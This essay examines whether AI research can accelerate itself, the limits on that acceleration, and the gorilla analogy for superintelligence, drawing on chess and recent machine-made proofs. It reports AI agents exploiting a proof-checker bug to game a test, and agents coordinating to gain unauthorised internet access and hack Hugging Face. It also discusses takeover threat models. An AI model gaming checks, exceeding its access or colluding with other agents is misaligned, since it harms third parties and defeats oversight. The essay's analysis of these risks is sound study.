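In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate whether AI has already reached the point where progress would speed up without more people or chips. They estimate that making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient raises a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. They assume that 1 per cent more research effort makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient, because both have roughly tripled each year. For progress to sustain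 itself, a gain of 0.065 points must therefore add at least 1 per cent to research effort, or about 15 per cent per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said that using Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points. At the threshold of 15 per cent per point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

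Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But the threshold is also uncertain, and would fall to about 10 per cent if 1 per cent more research effort made algorithms 1.5 per cent more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration but that the effect is getting stronger.

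AI companies also report that AI is rapidly taking on more of their own research and development. Anthropic says that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also says that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August, though it used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI says that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, but outsiders don't know the starting share. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

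None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Suppose AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before. The project would take 74 per cent as long, so it would go 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 80 per cent, the project would go five times as fast, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times. Most of the speed-up therefore comes when people have almost nothing left to do, and it could come suddenly after years in which automation made only a modest difference.

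The loop can also run through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce more capable AI. Tom Davidson and three other economists published a growth model in 2026 that combines such loops. According to Chan and colleagues, the model found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework to show that loops too weak to sustain acceleration on their own can sustain it together. For example, if the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops 0.5, the total would exceed the required 1.

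The economic loops would be slower because companies have to build factories and data centres. The three papers also share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate groups.

### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can already generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. If an expert-level system used 500,000 tokens to do one researcher's daily work, the same computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate holds only if such a system needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

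Those researchers would need computers to test their ideas as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments, with the rest going to final training runs. If bigger models require proportionally bigger experiments, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. If small experiments are a good enough guide to what will work in large models, better software alone might cause one. Researchers don't yet know which is true.

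Some algorithms also help only when there is enough hardware to use them. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. An artificial workforce might so invent good methods that make little difference until someone builds more data centres. This would also make the second row of the first table less reliable, since it assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace after spending stops growing.

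Acceleration could also be brief. If training a model has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI eliminates nearly all the compute needed for one of them, the whole process becomes nearly twice as efficient. Improvement then stops until AI can help with the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Machines could then get far ahead of people in those fields while remaining ordinary in others, so an explosion in AI research would not necessarily produce superintelligence in the usual sense.

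Software can improve on fixed hardware only if it starts a long way from the best possible. The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* questions whether the first human-level systems will be that far from it. Learning from data takes some minimum amount of computing. If human brains and early AI systems are already fairly close to that minimum, machines would still gain from more memory, data and speed, but people could limit their growth by controlling those resources.

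A commenter replied that human AI researchers are far from as good as a researcher could be. A paper in *Nature* in 2000 explained the advantages of a simple component for neural networks called the ReLU, but the field ignored it for about a decade before making it standard. A machine that had read everything could try many other forgotten ideas. The post's author answered that even an ideal reasoner would miss ideas that look obvious in hindsight, because no mind has the computing power to examine every hypothesis. The ReLU example is still good evidence that AI research has room for a large early gain, but it doesn't show how long rapid improvement could continue.

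### Obstacles to passing the human level

Language models learn mostly from a limited supply of material written by people. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, text on the internet will grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to demonstrate skills beyond their own. Developers have partly overcome these limits by having models attempt problems, checking the answers, and training on the successful attempts.

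Simply training a model on its own output can make it worse. AlphaZero avoided this by searching many moves ahead to find better moves than it could have chosen without searching, then learning to choose those moves directly. The same method should work wherever extra computation reliably produces a better answer and a machine can recognise it. It will be less useful in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and costly experiment.

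Genewein and colleagues raise a deeper worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, suggests that systems trained mainly on human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian scientific knowledge in that text. It would have no concept of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism, and they think it very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity. If such a barrier exists, the rapid rise in AI test scores may show only that machines are mastering what people already understand.

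The thought experiment is a harder test than it appears, because no person of that time could have passed it either. Physicists needed more than two centuries after Newton, along with better instruments and mathematics, to reach general relativity. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, as Newton did, or whether thousands of copies could go further if they had telescopes and a few decades. Researchers could try a version of this test by training a model only on texts from before a known discovery, although far less old text survives than a modern model needs.

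Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways past the barrier. Systems could learn new concepts directly from raw observations and from acting in the world, or large groups of human-level systems could achieve together what none could alone. If machines took only the second route, they would be much faster and more productive than people but would still think with human concepts. Deutsch expects a similar result for a different reason.

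Developers also need a way to tell whether a system that already outperforms people has improved. A faulty test is worse than none, because a system under pressure to score well may learn to exploit the fault. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly among the agents. Some other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. An improvement loop that relied on such a checker could make systems better at cheating without improving their mathematics.

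Machines could help by writing new tests, competing against one another or monitoring one another's work, as the objecting agents did. Scientific discovery could also serve as a test because it has no obvious upper limit, but discoveries come too rarely to guide day-to-day training. Genewein and colleagues consider measuring general ability above the human level an unsolved problem.

Some delays would remain even with good tests. Training a leading model can take three months or more. By the end of the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' example, software quality doubles about every 12 days, which is impossible if each doubling requires training a new model from scratch. Developers could instead keep improving an existing model, or find methods that need less training, but nobody knows how much time either would save. Advances that depend on the physical world, like better chips, would also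 have to wait for laboratories and factories, though simulations could replace some experiments.

Finally, governments or companies could decide to slow down. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on security tests coordinated with one another, got unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More such accidents could lead to strict limits on development. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects, according to a report cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Competition discourages slowing down, because a country or company that does so alone may fall behind its rivals. A pause by all the leading developers could delay the gap by years, but a delay of decades would require an agreement that lasted through many changes of government.

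### Forecasts

Most forecasts are about the conditions for a large gap rather than its size. In a small study METR published in August 2025, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put it at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent. At that faster rate, the ten tenfold increases in the first table would take little more than three years. The forecasters answered before most of the 2026 evidence on automated research existed, so their estimates may now be too low.

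Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He knows more than most people about the state of the technology, but his company has an interest in the prediction. Even if he is right, such a system would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, because if *r* were below 1, each successor would take longer to produce than the last.

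Genewein and colleagues don't give a date. They think a thousandfold increase in effective compute by the end of the decade is credible, but that current methods may just as well reach their limits by then.

Walsh argued in 2016 that runaway growth was improbable, but he still expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He thought people might have to program much of the improvement themselves, in which case the effects on society could be less dramatic. He therefore disagreed with writers such as Chalmers mainly about how far and how fast machines would go after passing people, and less about whether they would pass people within a few decades.

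## Where the comparison with animals holds and where it fails

Even if we could reliably predict when superintelligence will arrive, we would not know what it would be like to live alongside it. Writers who fear it would be disastrous for humans often point to gorillas, which are far stronger than humans but survive only where humans leave them room.

### The gorilla argument

In a 2015 radio interview, Bostrom said that intelligence explains people's power over other animals, and that machines more intelligent than people "also could be very powerful relative to us". His example was the gorilla, whose fate depends on what humans do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the same worry the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible*. Brock (2026) quotes Bostrom's interview to criticise it in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*.

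In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls his version the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He divides it into four claims. The words in brackets give the subject of each.

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans (intelligence).
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals (motives).
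3. Their goals will conflict with what people want (motives).
4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future (power).

The gorilla example supports the claim that greater intelligence leads to power, since the more intelligent species ended up in control. But it is not evidence about the motives of machines. Humans already had their own aims when they met gorillas, and Ngo thinks human success came partly from a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". A machine without such a drive could be far more intelligent than people and still do only what its owners asked.

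Ngo is most confident that people will build such machines, and least confident that the machines will pursue large-scale goals. The conclusion depends on all four claims being true, but he gives no figures for how likely they are. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be 6 per cent.

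### What the example can support

Brock complains that podcast guests ask listeners to imagine being the animal before anyone has explained what the machine can do. He thinks the gorilla comparison makes listeners picture helplessness. A proper argument, in his view, would identify what a machine could accomplish, then explain how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. He also objects to sliding from "better at a task" to "generally smarter" and then to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing".

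Brock adds that software can select actions that lead to an outcome without caring about it. He is right, but this is little reassurance, since a chess program wins games even though it presumably cares about nothing.

Some people who use the comparison concede much of this. Carlsmith, who likes to say that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans, calls the species argument "very far from airtight logic". He values it as an intuition pump, a short example that makes a possibility easy to grasp. Ngo borrows another example from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within a century. People would prepare even if they doubted that the message was genuine or the aliens hostile. Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to tiny risks. He thinks that if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1 per cent, the arguments for worrying about it would probably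 contain some basic confusion.

The gorilla example shows that a species can lose control of its future to a physically weaker one. It doesn't show how likely that is, because other pairs of species relate to each other differently. Bostrom tells a parable about sparrows that plan to raise an owl chick as their servant, implying that this will end badly for them. The forum essay *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do* accepts that the parable may fit AI, but points out that many other analogies exist, such as mutualism, where each species provides something the other needs. Bees and flowering plants are one example. Choosing the gorilla over the bee assumes most of the answer, so it is better to look at how machines and people would actually be related.

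### Language and trade

A gorilla can't ask a logging company to stop, offer it anything or find out what it plans to do next. People already share a language with AI systems, so they could do all three with an AI system.

In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, Noah Smith notes that his rabbit can tell sounds apart much better than he can. He suggests that if people could write contracts with rabbits and chimpanzees, they might pay them for such services. People could likewise sell machines whatever they still did relatively well. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or tend 100 gardens, while a person can write one report or tend five gardens. If the person tends five gardens in exchange for four reports, both gain. The person gets four reports instead of the one they could have written, and the machine gives up four reports instead of the five it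 would have lost by tending the gardens itself.

Trade of this kind is possible even when one side is better at everything. But the weaker side may not earn enough to pay for its food and land, and a machine that could take the gardens would not need to trade. Machines can also use language to influence people, which people can't do with gorillas. AI systems already change people's opinions more than elite debaters do.

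People and machines share a language, unlike people and animals. This is a large difference, but whether it protects people depends on whether machines need their cooperation and tell them the truth.

### Who made whom, and who supplies whom

People design AI systems, choose what they learn and supply their electricity, whereas gorillas had no such control over the first humans. This control is probably people's greatest advantage over AI at present. They can test a machine before they use it, withhold tools from it or cut off its electricity.

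Smith names three things that he thinks would remove the advantage:

- permanent autonomy and long-term memory;
- highly capable robots;
- automation of the whole chain that produces AI, from end to end.

He bets that an AI with all three could take control of the planet today, even though people still do some things better, because humans took over from animals that beat them at particular tasks. His example of chimpanzees' working memory is doubtful, but rabbits' hearing supports the point. He suggests that people who want to keep control should think about restricting at least one of the three. The bet is a guess, but the list is the kind of account that Brock asks for. It also shows that the difference depends on factories and permissions, which can change without machines becoming more or less intelligent.

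Building a system doesn't guarantee control of it, either. OpenAI built and trained the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Machines have also learned from human work, whereas humans never learned from the work of gorillas, and this gives people a starting point for understanding what machines produce. When an OpenAI model proved in October 2026 that Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations used in particle physics, is mathematically sound, it built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban had developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*) that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. By that account, the machine did what a larger group of people could have done, which is very unlike a human solving a problem for a chimpanzee.

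An AI system's results can depend on human work more than they first appear to. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. But learning from people doesn't ensure that a machine will share their aims, just as a spy can learn a country's language without becoming loyal to it.

### Teams of people and programs

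Unlike gorillas, which had no humans to help them against other humans, people can use AI to understand and compete with AI. They already do. For example, Terence Tao turned to an AI system for help with the machine-made disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, according to Noahpinion.

Chess players have the longest experience of such partnerships. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The programs caught both players' tactical mistakes, which removed much of Kasparov's usual advantage. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, apparently because they were better at managing the machines.

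For some years, a good team of humans and programs could beat a program playing alone. As programs improved, the human partner had less to add, and even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the human can now hardly do better than follow the program's moves.

Chess may exaggerate how fully machines can replace their human partners, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning a game. A person who uses AI to plan a city still has to decide what the city is for. People would therefore keep a role in planning, though they may not always be able to tell whether the plan is good.

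### Checking and finding

People can often check an answer they could not have found. To find the factors of 8,633 by hand, someone might divide it by each prime number in turn and succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. Anyone told that the factors are 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. For numbers with hundreds of digits, finding the factors can be beyond any existing computer, but checking them takes a computer a fraction of a second.

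Animals can't check human plans, but people can check some of a machine's answers, and this is an important difference. A person can try a password, run a program on test cases or measure whether a new battery lasts longer. Where answers are easy to check, people can use the machine's superior ability without having to trust it.

Many important answers can't be checked this easily. A government that follows an AI's economic advice may not know for ten years whether the advice was good, and will never see what would have happened otherwise. A program can pass every test and still contain a flaw that nobody tested for. People can also check an answer without understanding why it is right. Someone can confirm the factors of 8,633, for example, without knowing how to factor another number.

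### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

Chess programs have been far better than people for about twenty years, so researchers can use them to test whether the best humans can understand a much stronger player's ideas. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

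AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction among those numbers, written as a vector *v*. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it had considered and rejected. If *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup> are the numbers for the positions reached at the same step of the two lines, they looked for the simplest *v* that satisfied this condition at every step:

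*v* · *z*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup>

The product measures how strongly the concept is present, so a concept meets the condition if the better plan has more of it. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

They then discarded most of the concepts they found, keeping only those that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if examples of it helped another AI program choose moves in similar positions, and new if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. In one example, most players would capture with a rook to continue an attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which gives Black time to respond but is the only way to keep White's advantage.

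Four of the world's top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, first tried to solve positions unaided, then saw AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions that required the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report that the results "suggest an improvement" in finding AlphaZero's moves. The players' comments also indicated that they understood and appreciated its plans. Many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual principles of human play.

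This study is good evidence that people can learn some ideas from a machine much stronger than they are. But it had only four players, and all of them received the teaching, so we can't tell how much they would have gained from practice alone. It also measured whether they matched AlphaZero's choices, not whether they won more games. Most importantly, it excluded concepts that even another program couldn't learn from examples, so it doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

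Other research suggests that the overlap is large but incomplete. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in the program, although it had never seen a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different program that plays at grandmaster level, and detected ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers. In the deeper layers, which do more to produce its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people could learn but have not yet named, or ones that they could never learn.

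### How mathematicians have fared

Mathematics became a much harder test in 2026. Many of the new machine proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A successful check confirms that the argument proves the statement in the file. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the check can't confirm that the statement correctly expresses the famous problem. People have to check that separately, and even then they may not know why the result is true.

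On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, all written by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 groups and special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 42 per cent, or about 156, had a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which are often the easiest to check because a single case disproves a general claim.

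Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a mistaken sign and revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics. But Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI acknowledged publishing about half the results without full verification. The independent group of mathematicians that advised on the release has not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from one instruction to one AI agent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT replied, in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that people should treat such claims as unverified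 until others can use the model and repeat the results.

OpenAI's proofs have taken longer to understand than to check. One mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed technical difficulties from his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of the article, adds that the proof has not yet passed review.

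The Yang–Mills proof received a more careful check. A committee of five outside physicists confirmed that its Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page written proof. The result also covers only the first half of the official problem.

Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He developed it with the company's model Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day. They certified the proof of the classical hypothesis, but not of the broader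 version that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

The proof is about 17 million lines of code. Someone reading a line a minute for eight hours a day would need 97 years to finish it, though formal code spells out many steps that a mathematician would skip. Alpöge supplied the general strategy, which extends Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof for a simpler setting. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard says nobody yet fully understands the proof.

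### Whether the difficulty will last

Mathematicians have had these proofs for only weeks or months, and some of the difficulty comes from how companies publish them. Researchers at a meeting in London in October complained about secrecy and nearly impenetrable papers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. When OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, a Cambridge team found that the proof certified in Lean didn't match the written one. The team's leader, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who studied the paper to learn why the Lean proof works could therefore have been studying the wrong argument.

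In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better explanations and citations in future releases. Machines could also help shorten and explain the proofs people already have.

Some signs suggest that people can catch up. In December, outside researchers noticed that an OpenAI proof in theoretical computer science also settled a harder problem than the one the model had been given, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, a Ukrainian summary of a New Scientist report. They must have understood the argument well enough to see what else it proved. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof largely a "victory of human mathematics" because it relies on structures that people built.

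There is also some precedent for a proof that nobody can take in as a whole. In the 1970s mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, by having a computer check a very large number of cases. But people had worked out why checking those cases would settle the question, whereas some of the ideas that make the Riemann proof's method work came from the machine.

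If lecturers can teach a shortened version of that proof in ten years, it will resemble AlphaZero's concepts, which were hard to find but possible to learn. If the shortest explanation still runs to tens of thousands of pages, mathematicians will know that the hypothesis is true but won't be able to understand why. Even then, they would understand much more than a chimpanzee, which can't understand the question. They would know what had been proved, what follows from it and which tests the proof had passed.

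### What would carry over to machines

People facing machines far more intelligent than themselves would probably lose a direct contest, as gorillas would against people. They would also be unable to predict the machines' moves, much as a chess player can be sure of losing to a program without knowing how. If such machines had aims of their own and no longer needed human help, people's future would depend on those aims. The machines could do harm without being hostile, just as people have destroyed a great deal of gorilla habitat because they wanted the land for something else.

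Unlike gorillas, people would probably have some idea of what was happening. Gorillas don't know that governments or companies exist. People would know that the machines existed and roughly how they had come about, and could question them and check at least some of their answers. This is true even if some of the machines' ideas are permanently beyond human understanding, so it doesn't depend on Deutsch's claim that human minds are universal.

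Whether people kept control would depend on choices that gorillas never had. A hospital could require an AI to give reasons that its doctors can check, even though this would sometimes mean missing a better treatment, or it could follow recommendations that nobody there can assess. A company could keep people in charge of its chip factories and power supply, or hand control of them to AI. Competition would favour relying on the machines in both cases, because checking takes time and the machines would usually be right. People could therefore become as dependent on machines as gorillas are on humans without ever losing a fight, even while the machines still did what people asked.
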